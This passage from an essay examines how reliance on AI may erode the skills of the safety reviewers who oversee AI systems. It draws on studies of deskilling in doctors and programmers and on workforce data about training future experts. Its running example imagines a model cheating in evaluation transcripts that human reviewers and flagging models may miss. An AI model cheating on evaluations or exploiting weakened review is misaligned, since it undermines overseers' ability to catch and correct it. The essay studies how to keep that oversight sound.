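But evaluators immersed in a safety team may also come to share its faults as its assumptions start to seem natural, just as bank examiners can grow too comfortable with the bank. Many people in AI safety also know one another already and have read the same papers. METR's studies inside Anthropic have usually been short; the investigation of the break-ins was initially agreed to last eight weeks. Short stays reduce the risk of growing too close, but also limit what evaluators can learn.

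Nobody yet knows how these gains and losses balance out, because the arrangements are only weeks old. Anthropic now has both a model that reads its internal discussions and six outsiders who can take part in them. It could get some evidence with little extra work by having the model and the outsiders review the next draft risk report separately, before either sees the other's comments. A year later, it could list the problems that had come to light and check which ones each review had caught.

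## Trials and observational studies of skill loss

Developers rely on people to catch the mistakes that models make in risk assessments. But people who let models do most of the reading and drafting get less practice, which may make them worse at catching those mistakes. Researchers have tested for this kind of skill loss mainly in doctors, programmers and students.

### Why a reviewer might miss something

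Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example starts using a model that flags suspicious transcripts. Two years later she misses a transcript in which another model cheated.

She may have lost some skill through lack of practice (deskilling). To show this, the company would need to test her on transcripts without the flags before she started using the model and again afterwards. It would also need to test colleagues who never used the flags, in case the transcripts had become harder.

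A colleague who joined last year might miss the same transcript because he never learned what to look for. This is never-skilling, and a before-and-after test can't detect it because he had no skill to lose. To detect it, the company would have to randomly assign new reviewers to train with or without the flags, then test them all without flags.

The reviewer may instead be as skilled as ever but have trusted the model when it didn't flag the transcript, which would be automation bias. The company could measure this by comparing her accuracy on transcripts with wrong verdicts from the model and on similar transcripts with no verdict.

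*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) also describes "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that feels like a real one. For example, a new reviewer might come to believe from a model's explanations that unexplained code changes are harmless. A test would reveal the flaw only if it included cases that the model gets wrong.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

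The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

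The main analysis covers only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the AI tool arrived, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

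The study compares the months before the tool arrived with the months after, without randomisation, so anything else that changed over the winter could also explain the drop. It is called a randomised trial in some papers, probably because the clinics were taking part in one that assigned AI by date.

The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The study did not record how long they spent looking, which would have helped to settle this.

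The mix of patients also changed. The later group was slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but included more men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. However, the clinics had no record of why more than a third of the patients had the procedure, so the groups may have differed in ways that nobody could adjust for.

The drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be a return to normal after a few unusually good months.

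Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report another objection, that neither adenomas per patient nor advanced adenomas fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is similar to the main result. Advanced adenomas didn't fall at all, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a drop of nearly half.

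The procedures with AI are also hard to interpret. In the later months, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. Harder working conditions would lower the later detection rates, both with and without the tool, but so would a loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can count on the tool may pay less attention to spotting growths and more to other parts of the job, such as getting a clear view of the whole bowel. This could be a sensible way to work as long as the tool is available and correct. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues say they meant the study to generate hypotheses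 and that the field now needs proper trials.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor did a series without AI, then one with it, then another without it. The trial was prospective (planned in advance) but not randomised, because every doctor did the series in the same order. The researchers measured the percentage of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so their results are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

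| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. In the Polish study, the figure was 0.69. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a lasting loss of that size, but a smaller loss is still possible.

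Skill loss is harder to judge in the less experienced doctors. Their last series came about 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage normally improve with practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. A few of them also did very few procedures in the last series.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies got different results because they tested the doctors at different points. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish drop may have come from a temporary habit. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the tool, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

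A safety team that uses a model to flag transcripts will probably keep using it, so its reviewers are in much the same position as the Polish doctors. The reviewers' skill might come back if they worked without the flags, but that is of little help to a team that keeps using the model.

### Learning a new skill with AI

There is better evidence for never-skilling, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 professional programmers to complete a task with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, and the other half had only web search and documentation. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

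The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% reduction. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Their median time was about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some programmers with AI spent much of the session writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them themselves. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people acquire skill by trying, failing and revising, and that studying finished work is no substitute.

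How much people learned seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In three, people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking only conceptual questions, or by having the assistant write code and then working to understand it. Average scores for these three patterns were between 65% and 86%, compared with 24% to 39% for the others. Programmers who handed over the whole task were somewhat faster but learned little. However, only 26 people had the assistant, so each pattern describes just a few of them. They also chose how to use it, so the more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more.

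*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on whether AI also makes people give up sooner. They involved 1,222 people in total, and two were on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, people worked through 12 problems, some with a chatbot based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

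People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone who couldn't do fractions could solve that many by asking the chatbot. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI, but only six of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

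In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The harm to performance seems real, but the six-point estimate is more reliable.

Again, people who asked for hints or explanations did better than those who mostly asked for answers, solving 76% of the last problems compared with 65%. The group without AI did about as well as those who asked for hints or explanations. But people who had the chatbot and ignored it solved 89%, 12 percentage points more than the group without AI, though both had worked without help. Some of these differences must therefore come from the kind of person who turns down help.

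Participants also earned the same no matter how many problems they solved, so they had no financial reason to keep going. A safety reviewer has more reason to persist. Still, persistence matters in safety review, because signs of cheating may be deep in a long transcript.

Both studies took less than a morning, so they can't show whether the losses persist. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a longer study of people learning a game, in which those who could get AI help on demand learned less and were still behind weeks after the training ended. They also knew what was happening. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," but still clicked on it when stuck.

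### When AI help improves learning

AI can also teach people well. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) randomly assigned 194 Harvard physics students to learn a topic either from an AI tutor at home or in a well-designed class, then swapped the groups for the next topic. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The tutor guided them one step at a time and avoided giving away the answer.

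Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4 as maths tutors in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with the ordinary version did 48% better during practice than students who used a textbook without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose version gave hints written with teachers' help did 127% better than the textbook group during practice, but only about as well on the exam.

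Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better at colonoscopy, but their study looked back at the records of only six doctors. Research on earlier tools also gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews of classroom studies which found that calculators improved students' maths skills.

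The successful tutors depended on teachers who knew the right answers and the usual mistakes. Kestin and colleagues gave their tutor worked solutions to every problem. A company could write worked solutions to teach new staff to find bugs in a test, but nobody can write one for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### Catching a model's mistakes

A safety reviewer has to notice when a convincing analysis is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments that tested this skill in doctors, and most of the results are discouraging.

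In one study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists normally rated about 80% of mammograms correctly, but only 20% when the suggestion was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The ratings didn't affect any patients, and real systems make far fewer mistakes. But the frequent mistakes also gave the radiologists more reason than usual to become suspicious.

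People also rely on a system when it flags nothing. Ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the typical specialist's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but a transcript reviewer would make the same mistake if she trusted the absence of a flag.

Only one of the experiments that Sánchez describes in detail tested whether people catch deliberate errors in written advice from a language model. All 44 participants were doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For half of them, the available advice contained serious errors in three of six cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no added errors. The course evidently didn't fully protect them, but it may have helped. The experiment included no untrained doctors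 for comparison, so its results can't settle that question.

People may not notice that they have been misled. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who read misleading AI explanations did worse than students who read none, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. An executive might therefore learn very little about whether a reviewer is right by asking how sure she is.

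Some of this is not specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial of 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

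Sánchez suggests that people benefit most from AI advice when they can check it easily. A doctor can look at a spot the AI has marked and decide whether it is a growth, but checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much work as making one. This explanation seems plausible, though nobody has tested it directly. A model-written risk assessment is much more like the written diagnosis than the marked spot.

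### Which safety skills are most at risk

None of these studies measured AI safety staff or security analysts, so applying the results to safety staff means judging how similar the tasks are. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and much of the research on deskilling appears in medical journals, but the AI field has clearly paid the subject little attention.

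Reading transcripts is the closest match to the doctors' work, because reviewers also search a lot of ordinary material for rare warning signs. Suppose 100 transcripts contain cheating and a model flags 80 of them. If the reviewer did as well on the other 20 as the breast-screening specialists did without AI, she would find about 14. If she relied on the flags as much as the specialists relied on the AI, she would find about eight. The total would fall from 94 to 88. That is still far more than the 71 she would find alone, so the company would be right to use the model, but it could not assume that its reviewer was still checking as well as she used to.

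The company would also find it harder than a clinic to notice the change. A clinic can follow each doctor's detection rate because laboratories examine the growths that doctors remove, but a safety team rarely learns what its reviewers have missed.

Designing tests is more like Shen and Tamkin's programming task, because much of the work is finding out why a test gives a strange result, and the programmers with AI fell furthest behind in debugging. New staff who let a model build and repair their tests may learn less about how tests go wrong, which would also affect who is qualified to lead the work later. There is no comparable evidence about experienced test designers, or about the skill of deciding what to test, which the virologist in the earlier example had learned from watching beginners.

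Deskilling would be almost impossible to measure for estimates of catastrophic risk, because nobody knows how accurate the experts were to begin with. Automation bias is easier to study. If virologists who see a model's estimate of 0.4 give answers closer to 0.4 than virologists who don't, the model has influenced them, whether or not 0.4 is right. That influence could do harm even if the model is fairly accurate, since a panel whose members all lean towards the same number no longer provides independent opinions.

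### Countermeasures

One simple countermeasure is to make people answer before they see the model's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs, in which people had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation, but they still accepted some. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so a team in a hurry might soon drop them. Answering first should add little work to a risk estimate, because the virologist only has to write down her 0.3. It adds much more work for transcripts, because the reviewer has to read the whole transcript first.

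Prompts that make people think about their own confidence may help too. Tsim and colleagues describe a study of 80 student teams in simulated medical emergencies, where a tool for comparing confidence with performance improved the students' reasoning. Discussing the case as a team reduced their overconfidence but didn't remove it. Warnings may also help, since Kunar and Watson (2023) found that people detected more cancers when researchers stressed that the AI could be wrong.

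Many doctors recommend regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling periods with the system switched off and keeping separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Such records would also be useful to safety teams, because they would show whether skills are declining. But nobody seems to have run a trial of the practice periods, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that they would work. After the tool arrived, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If their skill did decline, working without AI almost half the time was not enough to prevent it.

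## Workforce data and historical cases on training future experts

A safety team can test whether its reviewers still read transcripts as well as they used to, but it can't as easily tell whether anyone will be able to replace them in ten years. Senior reviewers learned largely by doing routine work when they were junior, and developers now give much of that work to models.

### Surgical trainees who could only watch

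Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn skilled work, saw something similar happen to surgeons. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he spent two years observing traditional and robotic surgery at five sites and conducted interviews about training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands. A trainee begins with simple jobs such as holding tissue aside and stitching up, and gets harder parts of the operation as the senior surgeon comes to trust them. By the time they operate alone, they have taken part in many ordinary operations and know what a normal one looks like.

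A surgical robot lets one person control the camera and the instruments from a console, so the senior surgeon needs much less help. Handing the controls to a trainee also slows the operation. Trainees in robotic surgery spent most of their time watching, and when they did get a turn, the senior surgeon could take the controls back in a moment.

Only a minority of the surgical trainees became competent with the robot. This minority specialised in it early, at the expense of broader training, and rehearsed with simulators and videos. They also operated near the limits of their ability with little supervision, although hospital policy called for more.

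The robot reduced surgical training without anyone deciding to train fewer surgeons. Trainees had been learning by doing useful work, and the robot left less of it for them. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo describe the same problem in general terms in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). Apprentices in effect pay for their training by doing routine work for low wages, so an employer with a machine that does that work has less reason to take them on.

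The transcript reviewer in the earlier example knew that one model's silence was odd because she had read perhaps a thousand transcripts, most of them ordinary. If a model now screens the transcripts, a new colleague sees only the ones it flags, so he may get very little of the practice she had, even with the same job title.

Beane's fieldwork is good evidence of how trainees lose practice, because he watched it happen and could compare the two kinds of surgery. It doesn't show whether patients later did worse, or how much of the problem better simulators could solve.

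### Why a shortage appears late

Suppose a field has 100 senior experts. Each year 10% of them leave and ten trainees qualify, so the number stays at 100. Training takes five years. Employers then hire half as many trainees, because models do the work trainees used to do.

The number of experts stays the same for five years, because everyone who qualifies in that time had already started training. After that, only five people join each year, and the number of experts after *k* more years is 50 + 50 × 0.9^*k*.

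| Years after employers halve the intake | Senior experts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 6 | 95 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 15 | 67 |
| 25 | 56 |
| Eventually | 50 |

For the first five years, the decision seems to have no downside, since employers save half the cost of training and have as many experts as before. If they notice the problem in year ten and restore the intake at once, the number of experts keeps falling for another five years, to 67. Ten years after that, it is only about 89.

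These figures are invented, and real employers could also recruit from neighbouring fields or persuade people to retire later. Models might also let each expert do 50% more work, so that 67 experts could do the work of 100. But the delay doesn't depend on the exact numbers, so an employer who waits for a shortage of senior people before worrying about junior ones will be years too late.

### Nuclear weapons designers without nuclear tests

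Nuclear weapons designers suddenly lost practice when the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The laboratories had some of the most powerful computers in the world, but the designers insisted that their computer codes only approximated an explosion. Designers had to judge when to believe a result and how far a new design could depart from ones that had worked.

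Nuclear weapons designers had learned their judgement from older colleagues and by checking their own predictions against tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become "uninvented". A later team could build them again, but it would have to rediscover a good deal of what earlier designers knew.

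The laboratories responded to the danger by buying much faster computers, running experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, recording interviews with retiring designers and setting up courses for new ones. They also had data from more than a thousand past American tests, which new designers could use to check their calculations. For decades afterwards, the laboratories' directors reported that they saw no need to resume explosive testing.

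This is encouraging, but no one can fully verify it. The directors' reports are themselves expert judgements, and the laboratories gave up the test explosions that would check them. The laboratories were also maintaining old designs rather than inventing new ones, and maintenance needs less of the judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers were worried about.

The US nuclear weapons program lost some manufacturing knowledge. In the 2000s the government wanted to refurbish an old warhead that contained a secret material known as Fogbank, but found that it could no longer make the material. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Recovering the process took at least an extra year and $69 million.

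According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's later account, the new team's first batches failed because its raw material was too clean. The old process had left in an essential impurity, and the original workers hadn't known that it mattered. Exit interviews would therefore not have recovered this knowledge, nor would interviews have revealed the importance of the short lead in Collins's laser.

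AI safety teams could copy part of the laboratories' response by training new reviewers on old transcripts in which investigators have since established what the model did. These transcripts are the closest equivalent to past test data. A new reviewer could read a few hundred of them, mostly ordinary, and compare her verdicts with the investigators' findings, which would give her faster feedback than the senior reviewer ever had. But transcripts can go out of date in a way that data from a 1975 nuclear test does not, because the physics stays the same while models change. If she trains on transcripts from a model two generations old, she may learn habits that no longer apply.

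### Doctors who trained for fewer hours

Some fears about lost practice were exaggerated. In 2003, American hospitals limited residents, who are doctors training in hospitals after medical school, to an average of 80 hours of work a week. Many senior doctors warned that residents who saw fewer patients would become worse doctors.

Jena and colleagues (2019, *BMJ*) tested this with records of about 486,000 hospital admissions of older patients. Among patients treated by doctors in their first year after residency, 10.6% died within 30 days if the doctor had trained mostly before the limit on hours, compared with 9.6% if the doctor had trained under it. Care might have improved for other reasons, so they also looked at doctors ten years out of residency, all of whom had trained under the old hours. Their patients' death rate fell from 11.2% to 10.6% over the same period. After adjusting for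 differences between patients, the two declines were almost the same.

The study covers general hospital doctors but not surgeons, whose competence may depend more on how many operations they have done. It could also have missed a small effect, but a large loss of competence would probably have shown up.

The residents may have done better than Beane's trainees because they still examined patients, made decisions and found out what happened, only for fewer hours. The last hours of a very long week may not have taught them much. If so, a safety team could safely let a model take over some of a junior reviewer's transcripts, but it would be more dangerous to stop the reviewer from reading unscreened transcripts altogether. Two cases from medicine can't establish this, but it would be easy enough to try both arrangements with new staff.

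### Fewer questions from junior engineers

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. Programmers have been badly wrong about such gains before, however. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Staff mostly delegated tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept those that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation.

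That is a sensible way to divide the work, and it resembles how the robot surgeon divides it. A manager would once have given the boring, low-stakes, easily checked tasks to a newcomer.

Several people worried about their own skills. One said that when output comes so easily, it gets harder to take the time to learn anything. Others were starting to lose contact with colleagues because they now took their questions to Claude first. "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often," said one, who found this sad.

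Asking senior colleagues questions may matter for more than morale. Someone who asks a senior colleague why a test is failing may get an answer and also learn that nobody trusts the test. Claude can answer the question, often faster and more patiently, but it can pass on the warning only if someone has written it down. When junior people ask Claude instead, senior colleagues also lose a way to see who is struggling and who is ready for harder work.

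In the same survey, a senior engineer thought the tools had made junior engineers more productive and bolder in choosing projects. Staff also worked outside their own specialism more often, and estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would otherwise not have happened. They must have learned something from some of that work.

Anthropic did not report how many people had each worry or test anyone's skills. Its staff are also unusual because they build the product and get it early. The survey dates from August 2025, when the best available models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and staff said the split between the work they delegated and the work they kept was already changing.

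OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how many research tasks the company's agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October, the agents' completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

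The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This monitoring is dull, but a new researcher might learn from it what a healthy run looks like. If this is typical, the first dull tasks that agents are taking over are the ones that teach new researchers the most.

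These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they measure whether an agent finished the task, not who would have done it otherwise. A success rate of 46% doesn't mean that 46% of junior researchers are redundant, because somebody still has to identify the failed attempts. Checking the agents could become the new junior job, but it takes some experience to spot a plausible failure. One of Anthropic's security engineers described a suggestion from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way".

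### Unfilled posts and rejected applicants

AI safety seems to have a shortage of senior people and a surplus of junior ones. METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, had about 35 staff in August 2026 and offered up to $503,000 a year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger and that a lack of talent was limiting its growth, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

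Money does not seem to be the obstacle. That month METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to pay 35 people its top salary for about four years. Barnes said METR could already raise the money it needed.

Those salaries make it hard to believe that METR is short of staff because it won't pay more, though that is often true of employers who complain of a shortage. It may set a very high bar, and it competes with developers that can offer shares as well as a salary. In its June progress report, METR credited "strong interest from candidates" for several good appointments, including researchers from top PhD programmes, and said it had given permanent posts to some of its contractors. So METR has plenty of applicants, but too few that it thinks it can use.

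*Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, an Effective Altruism Forum post based on interviews with team leads, founders and hiring managers, reports that many talented juniors are entering the field but each senior researcher can mentor only a few of them well. Organisations that can't spare the time therefore hire only people who need very little supervision, even when they have the money to hire more.

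Fellowships exist partly to address this problem. MATS, one of the largest, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months, and it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Many mentors work with MATS only part-time, but training people with almost one mentor per fellow still takes a lot of researchers' time. Anthropic runs its own fellowship and has said that more than 40% of the first group later joined the company full-time.

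These figures show that good routes into the field exist. They are weaker evidence of how well the fellowships teach, because the fellowships select strong applicants who might have found safety jobs anyway. A three-month project is also quite different from years of routine work, and a fellow may publish a paper without ever reading an ordinary transcript.

Rapid growth makes the shortage of mentors worse. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time people. If a field grows by 25% a year, it was about a third of its current size five years ago (1/1.25⁵). Even if nobody ever left, only about a third of its people could have five years' experience in it. Unlike the field in the calculation above, AI safety never had plenty of senior experts, so if models take over its junior work now, most of its future experts will not yet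 have qualified.

### The dispute over entry-level jobs

Data on young workers in general are better. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs had no such decline. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work for them, and mostly absent in jobs where they use it to help them do the work themselves.

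Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) studied résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. After early 2023, firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff than comparable firms that did not, while their senior employment kept growing. This was mostly because the adopters hired fewer juniors; they did not dismiss more of them. Garicano and Rayo's theory predicts this pattern, which is easy to miss because company records don't include people who were never hired.

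Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. Job postings for programmers were falling before ChatGPT was released. Firms that want to shrink usually stop hiring first, which affects young people most, whatever the reason for shrinking.

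Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so a firm simply doing badly would not explain their result. But a firm might still cut junior programmers because of interest rates and keep its junior accountants. In Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's study, firms chose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning for fewer juniors may have been more likely to adopt it.

Studies of whole economies have found little effect from AI. The Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in earlier periods of technological change. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours. But workers in their early twenties are a small part of any economy, so junior hiring could have fallen without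 noticeably changing either result. All four studies also cover a period when AI agents could do much less than they can now.

None of these sources covers AI safety, and a decline in general software hiring could either reduce or increase the number of people entering the field. Many safety researchers and engineers learned their craft in ordinary software jobs, so fewer of those jobs would eventually mean fewer experienced recruits. In the short run, though, a bad job market may lead more young programmers to apply for safety fellowships.

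### What usage data leave out

Developers publish a lot of data on how people use AI, but Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains why these data can't show whether newcomers are still learning. They mostly record people using skills they already have (the "stock"), not acquiring new ones ("formation"). Fan calls this the stock–formation gap.

A person's output with AI can improve much more than their skill without it, and what they have learned is the change in their unaided skill. Suppose a new reviewer can find 40 out of 100 cheating transcripts alone. After six months of using a model's flags, he finds 90 with the flags but would find only 42 without them. The company's records contain only the 90, so the company would have to test him without the flags to discover that he has learned almost nothing.

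Usage data also come mainly from skilled people. Fan combined usage figures for Claude with the education requirements of 670 American occupations. Average use was 12% to 13% in occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree, and under 1% in those that need little preparation. This pattern is across occupations, so it can't show whether a particular user is an expert or a beginner in the subject they ask about.

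After ChatGPT came out, students on a large online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions and built-in tests spent less time on the problems it could solve. Their scores went up on unsupervised tests and down on supervised ones. Some of the students were presumably cheating, so anyone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that they were learning more.

Fan argues that if AI were eroding skill across the population, current data could not reveal it, but doesn't claim that this is happening. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, including delayed tests and new kinds of problem. For students, Fan expects this to need thousands of participants. A safety team has perhaps ten new people a year, so it could never measure a small effect this way, but it could find out if one of them can't work without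 the flags.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, goes further, arguing that organisations will mistake AI output for lasting ability. They will hire fewer people because the work still gets done, and discover what they have lost only when something unusual breaks. Rohde offers a theory but no new data, and a firm's success is weak evidence for or against it. A firm that cuts its junior posts and does well for years might have lost ability without noticing, or might not have needed the posts. Tests without AI help, like Fan's, could distinguish the two cases.

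### Newcomers who learn faster

Models could also speed up training. The best evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, and suggested what to say. With it, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained about twice as much, and the most experienced hardly gained at all. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

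During outages of the assistant, agents who had used it were still faster than they had been before it was introduced, so they had evidently learned something. In Fan's terms, both *Y* and *K* went up, apparently because the model learned habits of the best agents that nobody had taught explicitly and passed them on to beginners.

That is very close to what a safety team would want from a model trained on its best reviewer's scores. But a support agent handles many similar problems a day and learns within minutes whether the customer is satisfied, while a transcript reviewer may not learn for months, or ever, whether she was right.

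Trials of skill loss mostly found that people learned less when AI did the work for them, but Fan describes two in which people learned more. In one, with 211 participants, those given an AI assistant did better on a later test without it than those who had no access, and most of the gain remained a week later. In the other, with 968 participants, people practised talking with empathy and AI commented on their attempts, so they had to try first. They improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures, which is a very large effect.

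Models could also help more people enter the field. A newcomer without a famous university or a well-placed friend can now use a model to understand almost any published method and to build an evaluation that used to need a team of engineers. If mentors are scarce, a model that answers the easy questions leaves them more time for the hard ones. Mentors may not spend the time that way, though, and some at Anthropic just got fewer questions.

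The most radical reply is that future risk assessment may need far fewer experts, so a smaller supply would do no harm. In the calculation above, 50 experts would be enough if each did twice as much work. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of research task in seven months, and evaluation is partly the same kind of work. The assumption that today's number of safety staff will always be needed could easily be wrong.

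The size of the drop depends on whether models can do the parts that need judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests of this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that models can complete is still growing exponentially where a program can check the result. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

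METR's staff were judging models that could take over their own work, and they may have had firm ideas about what makes an evaluation useful. A blind comparison with evaluations by junior staff would be fairer, since most of those are probably not useful either. If the result is right, models have improved fastest at building and running evaluations and slowest at deciding which ones are worth building. METR's senior people learned to make that decision after years of building and running evaluations.
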